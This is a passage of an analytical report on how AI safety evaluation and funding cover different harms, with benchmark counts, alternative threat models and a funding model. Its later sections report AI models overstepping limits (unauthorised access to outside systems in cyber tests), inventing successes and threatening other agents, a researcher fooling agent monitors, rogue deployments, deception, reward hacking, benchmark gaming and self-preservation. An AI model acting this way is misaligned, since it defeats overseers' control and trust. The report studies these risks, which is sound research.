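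The number of people is also a constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety. They put METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. Assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and sometimes last only days. With so few people, assigning six to study deception for four months leaves noticeably fewer for anything else.

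How much it matters that a harm is left out of the developers' threat categories depends on how much inside access would help evaluators study it. Inside access helps a great deal with weapons, because a released model may refuse to discuss a pathogen, and an evaluator needs a version without those refusals to find out what information it can provide. It helps less with biased CV screening, because evaluators can run the paired-CV test on the public version. Inside access also matters for moderators' working conditions, energy use and teenagers' dependence on chatbots, because the evidence is in contracts, meter readings and usage records.

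Brundage and colleagues want audits with inside access to cover some of these subjects. Their proposed scope includes addiction to AI, emotional dependence and the facilitation of self-harm, which they group as "emergent social phenomena". By their reading, company policies cover this group only in part, and the Californian and New York laws don't cover it at all. Their scope and the developers' frameworks both omit the gradual loss of human skills.

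### The studies side by side

The table combines these findings with the tests described in earlier sections. "Not counted" means none of the studies gives a figure, though the work may exist. "Not a main subject" means the harm is not among the five kinds of risk that outsiders with non-public information focus on.

| Harm | Public benchmarks | Academic and other studies without inside access | Tests with privileged access |
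|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 17 questions in the six benchmarks; specialised tests such as LAB-Bench | not counted | main subject |
| Cyberattack | 31 questions in the six; specialised tests such as Cybench | not counted | main subject |
| Deception and loss of control | none in the six on evading oversight or self-replication; moderate to high coverage in agent benchmarks | not counted | deception is a main subject |
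| Automated AI research | none in the six | not counted | some, through tests of autonomy |
| Harmful manipulation | 642 questions in the six | not counted | some, in Transluce's pilot with OpenAI |
| Interacting agents | none in the six; high coverage in agent benchmarks | not counted | not a main subject |
| Bias and discrimination | 56,249 questions in the six, 96% of them from BBQ | 465 results | not a main subject |
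| Hate speech and other sensitive content | specialised tests of toxic language | 1,388 results | not a main subject, apart from some tests of safeguards |
| Privacy | not counted | 162 results | not a main subject |
| Teenagers' mental health | one demonstration test | not counted | not a main subject |
| Environmental costs | not suited to test questions | 154 results, limited by missing data | not a main subject |
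| Conditions of data workers and moderators | not suited to test questions | no results | not a main subject |

The studies are mostly consistent with each other because they cover evaluators who choose harms for different reasons. General benchmarks contain many questions on bias and few on weapons because their makers wanted to measure knowledge, reasoning and familiar faults. Developers invite outsiders mainly to study weapons, cyberattacks and deception, because those dangers could change a release under the developers' frameworks. Academic researchers work on whatever they can study through a public product.

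### Where the premise holds

The premise that harms outside the usual categories lack evaluators is false for bias, hate speech and unequal performance across groups. All three have many evaluators, though the bias questions rely too heavily on BBQ. None of the counts shows whether these evaluators have enough money. The premise is also mostly false for interacting agents, which few frameworks mention but which now have public benchmarks and their own funding call.

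Tests with privileged access follow the leading developers' threat categories. Outsiders seldom get non-public information to study harms missing from the developers' lists. This limits research most when the evidence of a harm is in company records. Moderators' working conditions are the extreme case, with no third-party results, while environmental and mental health studies have to fill important gaps with estimates.

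Even there, the premise's causal claim is unsupported, because none of these studies traces a gap to a funder's list. Reuel and colleagues recorded who published each evaluation and how detailed it was. Prandi and colleagues sorted questions, Yu and colleagues examined how benchmarks work, and Brundage and colleagues described the field in general terms. None of them classified evaluations by funder. The causes that appear in their evidence are secrecy, fear of embarrassment, politics, a shortage of staff and the difficulty of measurement.

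A researcher could begin to fill this gap with the dataset that Reuel and colleagues have published. Peer-reviewed papers usually name their funders, so the researcher could record who funded each outside study and compare the subjects. The results would need careful interpretation, because a funder's name doesn't always reveal why it paid. Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the paper, acknowledges partial support from Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among others, for work that includes a study of what AI companies fail to report. The comparison also couldn't explain the empty entry for moderators' working conditions, which has no papers whose funders could be checked. Explaining it would require knowing whether anyone had asked for funding and been refused.

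## Threats that fall outside the common categories

Counts of benchmarks and papers cover only harms that someone has already named and categorized. Researchers have also described routes to severe harm that the developers' three common categories miss or only partly cover. Such an alternative threat model is useful to an evaluator if it lays out specific causal steps and a test could detect at least one of them. Five of these models are developed enough to examine, although existing tests usually cover only some of their steps.

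### Gradual loss of human influence

By loss of control, developers mostly mean a model that evades its overseers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if every model did what its designers intended. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to run them. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. The workers who grow, ship and serve coffee also buy things with their wages, so businesses have to make what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could undo this in several steps:

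1. AI does more and more work better or more cheaply than people, and competition pushes firms to use it and to let it make decisions.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. People have less to spend, so firms have less reason to serve them.
3. States raise more of their revenue from AI profits and less from citizens' work, which weakens their incentive to represent citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement.
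5. People can no longer direct resources or decisions. In the worst case they can't afford land, energy or food.

The argument depends heavily on its second step, which a state might prevent by taxing AI profits and paying the money out to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their influence against attempts to protect people's economic power, so the state would have to act early. The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving without interruption, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies as an assumption of gradual scenarios generally.

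No pre-release test of one model could detect whether people will lose their livelihoods and authority to AI, because that depends on how a whole society uses many models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from AI capability through widespread use to people being unable to earn a living, and places much of the risk management after widespread use begins. A test would have to track indicators such as labour's share of income or the share of important decisions that people still make. But GDP could grow quickly while this happened, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the possibility that nobody would detect the loss until people had already given up their authority. It also lists questions that Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to answer: how to tell AI that extends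 people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, where the tipping points are, and which remedies work.

Evaluators can measure a small version of the problem in individual users. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants support a person's capacity to shape their own future. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found users who treated the AI as an authority figure. It also found assistants that wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users then appeared to follow word for word. In users' feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, but the study couldn't establish why. These results give some evidence of how readily people hand over decisions, but they don't cover taxes or political representation, on which the later steps depend.

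None of the funding calls described earlier includes this threat. Britain's systemic grants on work and automation partly cover its early steps, as does the economic impacts topic in Anthropic's 2024 call.

### Seizure of power by a small group

People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) describes how AI could remove that check. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into models that the government and army then adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. People who no longer need much help from others can act before anyone organises against them.

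Concentration of power was the second most common worry among experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues. It seemed to have no obvious test, but partial ones now exist. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models requests for help in shifting power. Models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without loss to anyone else, 14.5% of requests to weaken someone else, and 23.6% of requests to take power from another party. Refusals of this last kind rose from 13.8% when the loser was an individual to 41.3% when it was a society, so models gave at least some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society.

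That isn't necessarily a failure, because the requests specify no illegal method and a model that refused to help anyone compete for power would be useless to a candidate for office. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, so the models might respond differently in normal use. Their results are better evidence of uneven treatment, since models from both countries were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others.

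*The Dictatorship Eval*, by Hall, used more plainly authoritarian requests, such as building a mass surveillance system or rigging a model to hide safety problems from inspectors. Hall ran 138 scenarios in March 2026 on five models, all since superseded. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. In the hardest version, Hall asked for routine programming on software whose authoritarian purpose was clear from the code, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database. Other models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet compared a sample of the grades with human ratings.

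The benchmark *AuAu* (2026) measures authoritarian leanings. All 17 models tested agreed substantially with authoritarian statements in psychological questionnaires, but they expressed such views much less in realistic tasks.

None of these tests can rule out a hidden loyalty. As Hall points out, the head of an AI company might change a model at will, and tests of the public version wouldn't detect it. An evaluator would need to know how the company trained the model and who could alter it, which requires much deeper access than a benchmark does. Judging by their calls for proposals, the main evaluation funds haven't paid for these tests. Most of the PowerBench team work at Argentine universities or the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub.

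### Failures among interacting agents

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the failures of groups of agents by what the agents are trying to do. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate. Agents with different goals may fight when they could have bargained. Agents that are supposed to compete may collude. Making each agent faithful to its owner doesn't prevent conflict, because the owners' interests may clash.

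Small faults in separate agents can also combine into a larger one. Suppose a lender, a landlord and an insurer each use an agent that approves people from one ethnic group 95% as often as everyone else. Each agent might pass a fairness test that allows a gap of that size. But if the three decisions are independent, someone from that group who needs all three approvals will get them about 86% as often as other applicants (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Testing each agent separately would not measure this combined gap.

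Hammond and colleagues want tests of how well models cooperate and whether groups of agents can do dangerous things together. They also want open-ended simulations and studies of how closely those simulations match real use. Some tests already exist. *Colosseum* (2026) audits collusion among agents that are meant to cooperate. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* describes a benchmark in which one model manages another that refuses to do a task. Only Anthropic's models avoided both threatening the subordinate and inventing a success. The benchmark measures how a model treats other agents, but it does not test a market or a power grid with thousands of them.

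Developers may need to test their agents together, but each has commercial reasons to keep its system private. Hammond and colleagues suggest that government institutes or the Frontier Model Forum could arrange joint tests. This threat model has attracted funders, including the backers of the $10 million call in 2026. Staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also helped write the 2025 report, so the threat model was already familiar to the developers.

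### Psychological dependence and delusion

A company designs a chatbot to hold people's attention. A user who finds it hard to stop spends more time with it and less with friends or family. When the user becomes suicidal or starts to believe something untrue, the chatbot agrees with them or fails to direct them to someone who can help. No attacker is involved, and each reply may look harmless.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers miss such harms because they test models with a typical adult in mind. The paper identifies five factors that affect how much a model harms its users, including whether they understand what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, and whether it replaces human company. Adolescents are vulnerable because they respond strongly to rewards and have less self-control. More of the five factors raise the risk of harm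 in old age than at any other stage of life, yet Williams and Scurrell find no protective rules specifically for older people.

They propose measures that suit the harm better than a set of test questions would:

- how long a user takes to end a session, and how soon they return
- the ratio of time spent with AI to time spent with people, followed over months
- how reliably the chatbot directs a user in distress to human help
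- for working adults, how often they override a wrong answer and how well they perform unaided

The last of these would suit the radiologists who lose the ability to read scans. Most of the others need records from real users, and Williams and Scurrell think pre-release checks on content can't detect harm that accumulates over months. Their proposed framework has no results yet, and some of the cases behind it are allegations in lawsuits. The exposure is large, however. In a 2025 survey they cite, 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions.

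Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different ages. The lawsuits could reveal internal usage records that outside researchers lack. OpenAI also funds research on this subject.

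### Languages and places the testers don't know

A developer may train its model to pass safety tests that a team in California wrote in English about the harms it knows, then sell the model worldwide. If someone in Lagos asks for something dangerous in Yoruba, the model may still help. If English-language newspapers don't report the incident, it may never reach the databases that developers consult when they revise their tests.

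Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls the mismatch between the people a test was written for and the people who use the system the "threat-model coverage gap". He disputes the claim that automated red-teaming makes human testers unnecessary. Automated attackers find more faults on standard benchmarks, faster and more cheaply, but a benchmark fixes the list of harms in advance, and searching that list better can't reveal a missing harm. A program that tests for malware, weapons advice and English hate speech could try ten million prompts without discovering that a model uses a phrase that people in one country recognise as a call to attack a minority.

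He takes one precedent from banking. For about twenty years, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and abuse of human procedures, and almost none from breaking the codes. Researchers from other backgrounds later developed attacks that read a secret key from a device's timing or power use.

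Another precedent comes from medicine. From 1977 to 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could bear children out of most early drug trials, so the evidence on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Similarly, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mainly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

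These cases support Gaikwad's claim that a sound test can mislead people about those it left out. They give weaker support to his remedy of involving more evaluators from other backgrounds. Anderson learned about the fraud by studying what had gone wrong in use, and good incident reports might have shown the same thing. Researchers had documented the oximeter problem by 2005, but it still went uncorrected for years.

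In a small experiment, Gaikwad also translated 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark, into five other languages and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Fifty were standard requests and 25 came with a passage of context.

| Language | Unsafe answers to 50 standard requests | Unsafe answers to 25 requests with context | Total of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
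| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Of the 375 prompts in the five other languages, 35 (9.3%) received unsafe answers, compared with none of the 75 in English. If those 35 answers had been spread at random across all 450 prompts, the probability that none would be in English is 0.0013.

The difference between English and the rest is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is less clear. Machines did the translating and the grading, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six answers that the highest Yoruba figure is based on. Gaikwad tested one model, far weaker than the leading ones, and he presents the result as proof only that the gap can exist. He also dropped a set of copyright prompts after finding that the model failed them in Yoruba because it couldn't write Yoruba lyrics.

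The experiment doesn't test his main claim either. He translated an English list of harms, so the unsafe answers were all to requests already on the list. The experiment shows that protection against known harms can fail in other languages, which an automated attacker could discover if told to try them, but it didn't reveal any harm missing from the list. He cites better evidence of missing harms in UbuntuGuard, a benchmark that 155 African experts helped build by writing their own queries. It found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

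The strongest objection Gaikwad considers is that companies patch faults as users report them. He accepts that this works, and thinks it may explain why his rates are far below the 79% that other researchers measured on GPT-4 in 2023, though they used a different model and method. He answers that patching addresses only the incidents somebody records, and incident databases draw mostly on English-language news.

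Gaikwad names three results that would count against him:

1. An automated attacker limited to an English-centred list finds harms specific to other places as often as local evaluators do.
2. The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries.
3. Incident reports show no bias by language or access, and developers absorb harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English.

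His own experiment was a first test of the second. PowerBench offers some evidence against him. Within each model, refusal rates differed greatly between languages, but the languages with higher rates varied from model to model, so the differences largely cancelled out on average. PowerBench measures refusals rather than harm, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that a single model is a poor basis for claims about which languages get less protection.

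Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, designed his test to run on a laptop in about two hours so that people outside well-funded laboratories could repeat it. He wants regular funding for evaluation outside the West. Anthropic's 2024 call asked for tests in more languages, but those tests were of general capability.

### Who searches for unlisted risks

Testers can also look for dangers without a list, through open-ended red-teaming. They explore a model to see what goes wrong, whereas ordinary red-teamers check for faults they already expect. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed whether the twelve published frameworks commit companies to this kind of search. Their organisation, SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores run from 0%,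 for a subject missing from the framework, through 10% for a bare acknowledgement, to 100%. One researcher gave the initial score on each criterion and two others reviewed it.

| Developer | Company's own search before release | Outsiders' search before release | Search after release | Process for acting on new risks found after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
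| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 10% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for both internal and external searches for new risks before release. Only Amazon received any credit for external searches. Scores were somewhat higher after release, mainly because Meta searched for new risks and had a way to feed them back into its analysis.

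These scores cover written commitments, and a company may search without promising to. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic no credit for open-ended red-teaming that it described in a 2022 research paper, because the practice doesn't appear in its framework. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, though G42 scored low on searching. The standard is deliberately strict, and no company scored above 34% overall.

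In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and conceded that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The 2025 version, which introduced the five criteria for including a danger, scored zero for searching for new risks before release. OpenAI now has a way to decide whether a proposed danger belongs on the list, but no longer promises to look for new ones.

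Funders, too, rarely pay for a search for threats that nobody has described. The closest example was the open-ended national security item in Anthropic's 2024 call. Most grant applicants have to say what they are looking for, which is awkward when the threat is still unknown.

### A new threat model or a new category

A search can turn up a harm that fits none of the categories, or a new threat model within a familiar one, such as cyberattack. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives a group of organisations access to a model that is very good at hacking, so that they can strengthen their defences before criminals have anything similar. Restricting access is a safeguard against criminals, but *The Coup That Arrived Early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the same restriction as an instance of the exclusive access that Davidson warns about. An evaluator could run the same hacking tests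 for both threats, but the threats differ in who might misuse the ability, and in whether a high score is a reason to keep the model among a few organisations or to worry that only they have it.

A harm needs a new category if tests in the existing categories wouldn't detect it, regardless of who the attacker is. For example, a hacking exercise or virology quiz wouldn't detect teenagers' compulsive use of a chatbot, or hotels' pricing agents learning to keep prices high.

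Gradual loss of human influence is easy to misclassify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* calls it "gradual loss of control", so a funder could reasonably place it under its existing loss-of-control heading. But tests in that category usually check whether a model deceives its overseers or resists shutdown, and an obedient model could still replace most of a country's workers. A funder that lists loss of control but funds only tests for disobedience could therefore appear to cover gradual loss of influence when none of its grantees studies it.

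Stelling and colleagues don't separate the two in their scoring, because a company can get credit for finding either. The distinction matters more to applicants, since the AI Safety Fund's biology and cyber calls were open only to new threat models. A team studying seizures of power could have tried to meet Open Philanthropy's condition about global catastrophe, but a team studying dependence on chatbots would probably have had to apply elsewhere.

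## Should funders spread evaluation money across more categories?

The fifth premise, that funders should spread their evaluation money differently, depends on what one more grant would achieve in each category. Researchers who study dependence on chatbots or seizures of power have few places to apply for this money, but that alone doesn't mean funders should give them more. There is a good case for leaving most of the money where it is.

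### The case for concentration

The central categories include harms that nobody could undo, such as a pandemic. By contrast, an employer can replace a biased hiring model and compensate the applicants it marked down. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone uses AI to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and better tests would cut that chance by a tenth. The tests would then save 10,000 lives on average. These figures are invented, but a funder who believes anything close to them needs a strong reason to move money elsewhere.

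Events in 2026 made these dangers less hypothetical. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattack, making it the first model the company had rated Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Another OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems that summer.

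Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. An evaluation is worth more when someone acts on the result, and people are less likely to act on a bias score.

There were warnings about biology too. Axios mentions Stanford researchers who used AI to create a synthetic virus. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited concerning results from uplift trials and possible attempts at bioweapon misuse that the company had blocked. Amodei was defending the company's record, so he had a reason to stress the threat its safeguards address.

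Few people can do the most demanding tests, and funders can't quickly train more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR still thinks current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have raised the alarm almost immediately. If a funder drew that researcher away to study something else, the loss would be much greater than the cost of the grant.

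Testers can also do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cyber evaluations built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Experienced testers can cause harm too. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it then did for all its cyber tests, and has since stopped doing so. OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to recommend security controls to the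 outside groups that run its riskier evaluations.

These incidents are a good reason to give funding for cyber evaluations to groups that can contain their tests. They are also a reason to steer some newcomers towards other subjects, since testing a hiring model with pairs of CVs doesn't risk breaking into someone's network by accident.

Concentrating evaluation money makes results easier to compare, because separate grants for unrelated harms would produce results with no common scale. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information from the companies. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that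 they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it reach a conclusion without the caveats that its earlier projects needed.

Repeating an assessment is also useful, because the second group may disagree with the first. METR (2026) found in May that an Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic made a new assessment in August, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If funders had avoided paying for work that the company was already doing, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the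 threshold was in doubt.

However, repeating an evaluation takes access as well as money. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a third group with access to it might well have read it differently.

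### How much the central categories still need

These arguments would matter less if evaluators had nearly finished with weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but they haven't. In October 2026, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

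Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. If a quick review can find weaknesses this serious, the category is far from saturated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

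But weak evidence doesn't prove that more money would soon strengthen it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to game them. If the main obstacle is a missing method, funding a second team to run the same benchmarks will add little, while funding someone with a new method might add a lot or nothing.

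Empirical support is also uneven within a single listed category. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help a model escape human control. Three raters judged whether each study actually measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A study that failed on any one of these counted only as speculative evidence.

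| Property | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | weakly plausible | seven assessments, with several independent demonstrations under artificial conditions |
| Reward hacking | weakly plausible | two studies that agree, though the behaviour was rare |
| Agency | weakly plausible | few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits only the training situation) | weakly plausible | few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
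| Persuasion | weakly plausible | few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Self-preservation | weakly plausible | few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Autonomous replication | speculative | two studies that disagree |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | weakly implausible | two studies in favour, but the soundest one against |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean that the danger is unlikely. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, so the verdicts are only weak evidence about Astra. The situational awareness verdict is especially sensitive to scoring. Stricter scoring changes it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

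The number of studies on each topic may be more useful to a funder than their verdicts. A good third study of autonomous replication, where the existing two contradict each other, would probably be more informative than an eighth assessment of deception. So a funder can spread its money more sensibly without leaving the category. Uuk and colleagues also point out that tests of persuasion and replication help with threats from human attackers, so one grant can serve two categories. They left out gradual loss of control, so it has no rating.

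Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources neither to dismiss loss of control nor to divert resources to it from risks with stronger evidence. A funder who followed that advice strictly would keep funding research on the best-studied risks, which are partly the best studied because funders paid for that research. Uuk and colleagues allow for one form of this problem, warning that loss of control may look less well supported than simpler risks even when the danger is comparable, and they want regulators to adjust their expectations.

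### What the next grant is worth

A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Let h be the expected harm in a category, meaning its probability multiplied by its size. Let x be all the money that anyone has spent on evaluating it, including the developers. Suppose that evaluation removes a share of the harm equal to

r(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k)

where k measures how expensive progress is. Spending k removes 63% of the harm and spending 2k removes 86%, so each further unit of money does less. The total benefit is h × r(x). The value of the next unit of money is the slope of that curve:

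(h/k)e^(−x/k)

The next grant should go to the category where this number is highest.

If a large category has a harm of 100 and a small one has a harm of 10, with the same k, and the small one has received no money yet, the first unit of money spent on the small category is worth 10/k. The next unit spent on the large category is worth the same when 100e^(−x/k) = 10, which gives x = k × ln 10, or about 2.3k. By then evaluation has removed 90% of the larger harm, leaving 10, the same as in the small category.

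If the small category is five times harder to evaluate, its k becomes 5k and its first unit of money is worth only 2/k. Even if its harm is real and neglected, funding it becomes worthwhile only after the large category has received k × ln 50, or about 3.9k, which removes 98% of the larger harm. This supports the funders who concentrate, and for longer than many critics would expect.

After the wait, the two categories should share each additional pound equally if they have the same k, even though one began with ten times the harm. If the small category is five times harder, meaning that it takes five times as much money to use up the same proportion of its opportunities, it should get five-sixths of each additional pound.

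The harms of 100 and 10 are illustrative. The next table, also illustrative, shows the harm remaining, out of 110, for three total budgets and four ways of dividing them. Both categories have the same k.

| Total budget | All to the large category | 10% reserved for the small one | Even split | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 46.8 | 49.7 | 66.7 | 46.8 |
| 3k | 15.0 | 14.1 | 24.5 | 14.1 |
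| 6k | 10.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

When money is scarce, splitting it evenly is a much worse mistake than reserving 10% for the small category. The reserve adds 2.9 units of harm at a budget of k and prevents 4.3 at a budget of 6k. Since nobody knows which row matches the real world, a small reserve is a reasonable hedge. The hedge is weaker for harms that are difficult to test. If the small category is five times harder to test, the reserve adds 3.7 units of harm at a budget of k and prevents only 0.9 at 6k. The case for a reserve is therefore stronger for biased CV screening than for the slow erosion of radiologists' skills, unless the second harm is much larger.

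Nobody knows the inputs, and guesses about harm don't always favour the developers' categories. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for concentration of power. If the catastrophes were equally bad, funders would need to put only about 0.15k into weapons and cyberattacks before funding evaluations of concentration of power. If concentration of power were also five times harder to evaluate, they would need to put in about 1.8k first, so nearly all of the case for waiting to fund that harm's evaluations comes from the difficulty of testing.

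Nobody has measured k for any category. Nobody has added up x either, because developers don't publish what they spend on their own tests and many funders publish only totals that aren't broken down by category. In the developers' categories, x is probably higher than an independent funder's own records suggest. Still, METR's disagreements with Anthropic suggest that outside work keeps much of its value in categories where the company has already run its own tests.

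The shape of the curve is also a guess, and it could be wrong in at least four ways.

- Evaluation may never be able to remove all of the harm. Uuk and colleagues doubt that anyone could responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. If tests could remove at most half of the larger harm, the small category's wait would fall from 2.3k to about 1.6k.
- Old work may lose its value. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model had met the answers in training. The company built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws. If tests go stale this quickly, x shrinks every year, which favours continued spending on cyber.
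- The first grant in a new field may achieve nothing until a team and a method exist. The curve would then start flat, and one substantial programme would do better than ten tiny grants.
- A result may lead nowhere. A perfect test of emotional dependence reduces no harm if no company, regulator or court uses it.

### Ways to widen coverage

Funders who accept the case for hedging can do so in several ways, each with at least a partial precedent.

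| Design | Existing example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open track | the AI Security Institute's systemic grants | more than 300 applications for 20 awards |
| Reserved share | the sociotechnical lot in the European Commission's tender | less money for graver risks if they are still short of it |
| Call for new threat models | "other national security risks" in Anthropic's 2024 call | weak proposals, and some that are dangerous to publish |
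| Published portfolio counts | the Frontier Model Forum's list of eleven grants | staff time, and secrecy about biology |
| Evaluators from other regions and disciplines | Technopolis Group's consortium for the European Commission | computing, access to models and help from scarce experts |

In an open track, applicants choose which harm to study. Unsuccessful applicants do most of the work of applying. If 300 applications took two weeks each, that would be nearly 12 years of work for one person, and the 20 winners would account for less than a year of it. A short first stage, like Open Philanthropy's one-hour form, avoids most of this wasted work. Reviewing is also harder, because reviewers have to compare a study of wearable devices with one of disinformation rather than rank ten cyber benchmarks.

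An open track works best when there are already researchers who could work on the neglected subjects. The thousand or so applications for OpenAI's mental health grants suggest that this is true of some subjects. An open track works poorly if all the applicants have already learned to write hacking tests, because it gives them no reason to switch subjects.

A reserved share better protects a neglected subject, because a bias project then competes only with similar projects. The policy researchers and consultants who won the Commission's sociotechnical lot would probably have struggled in a single competition against specialists in weapons and cyberattack. The reserve has to be large enough to pay for a working team, and the funder should be willing to reduce it if no good proposals come in.

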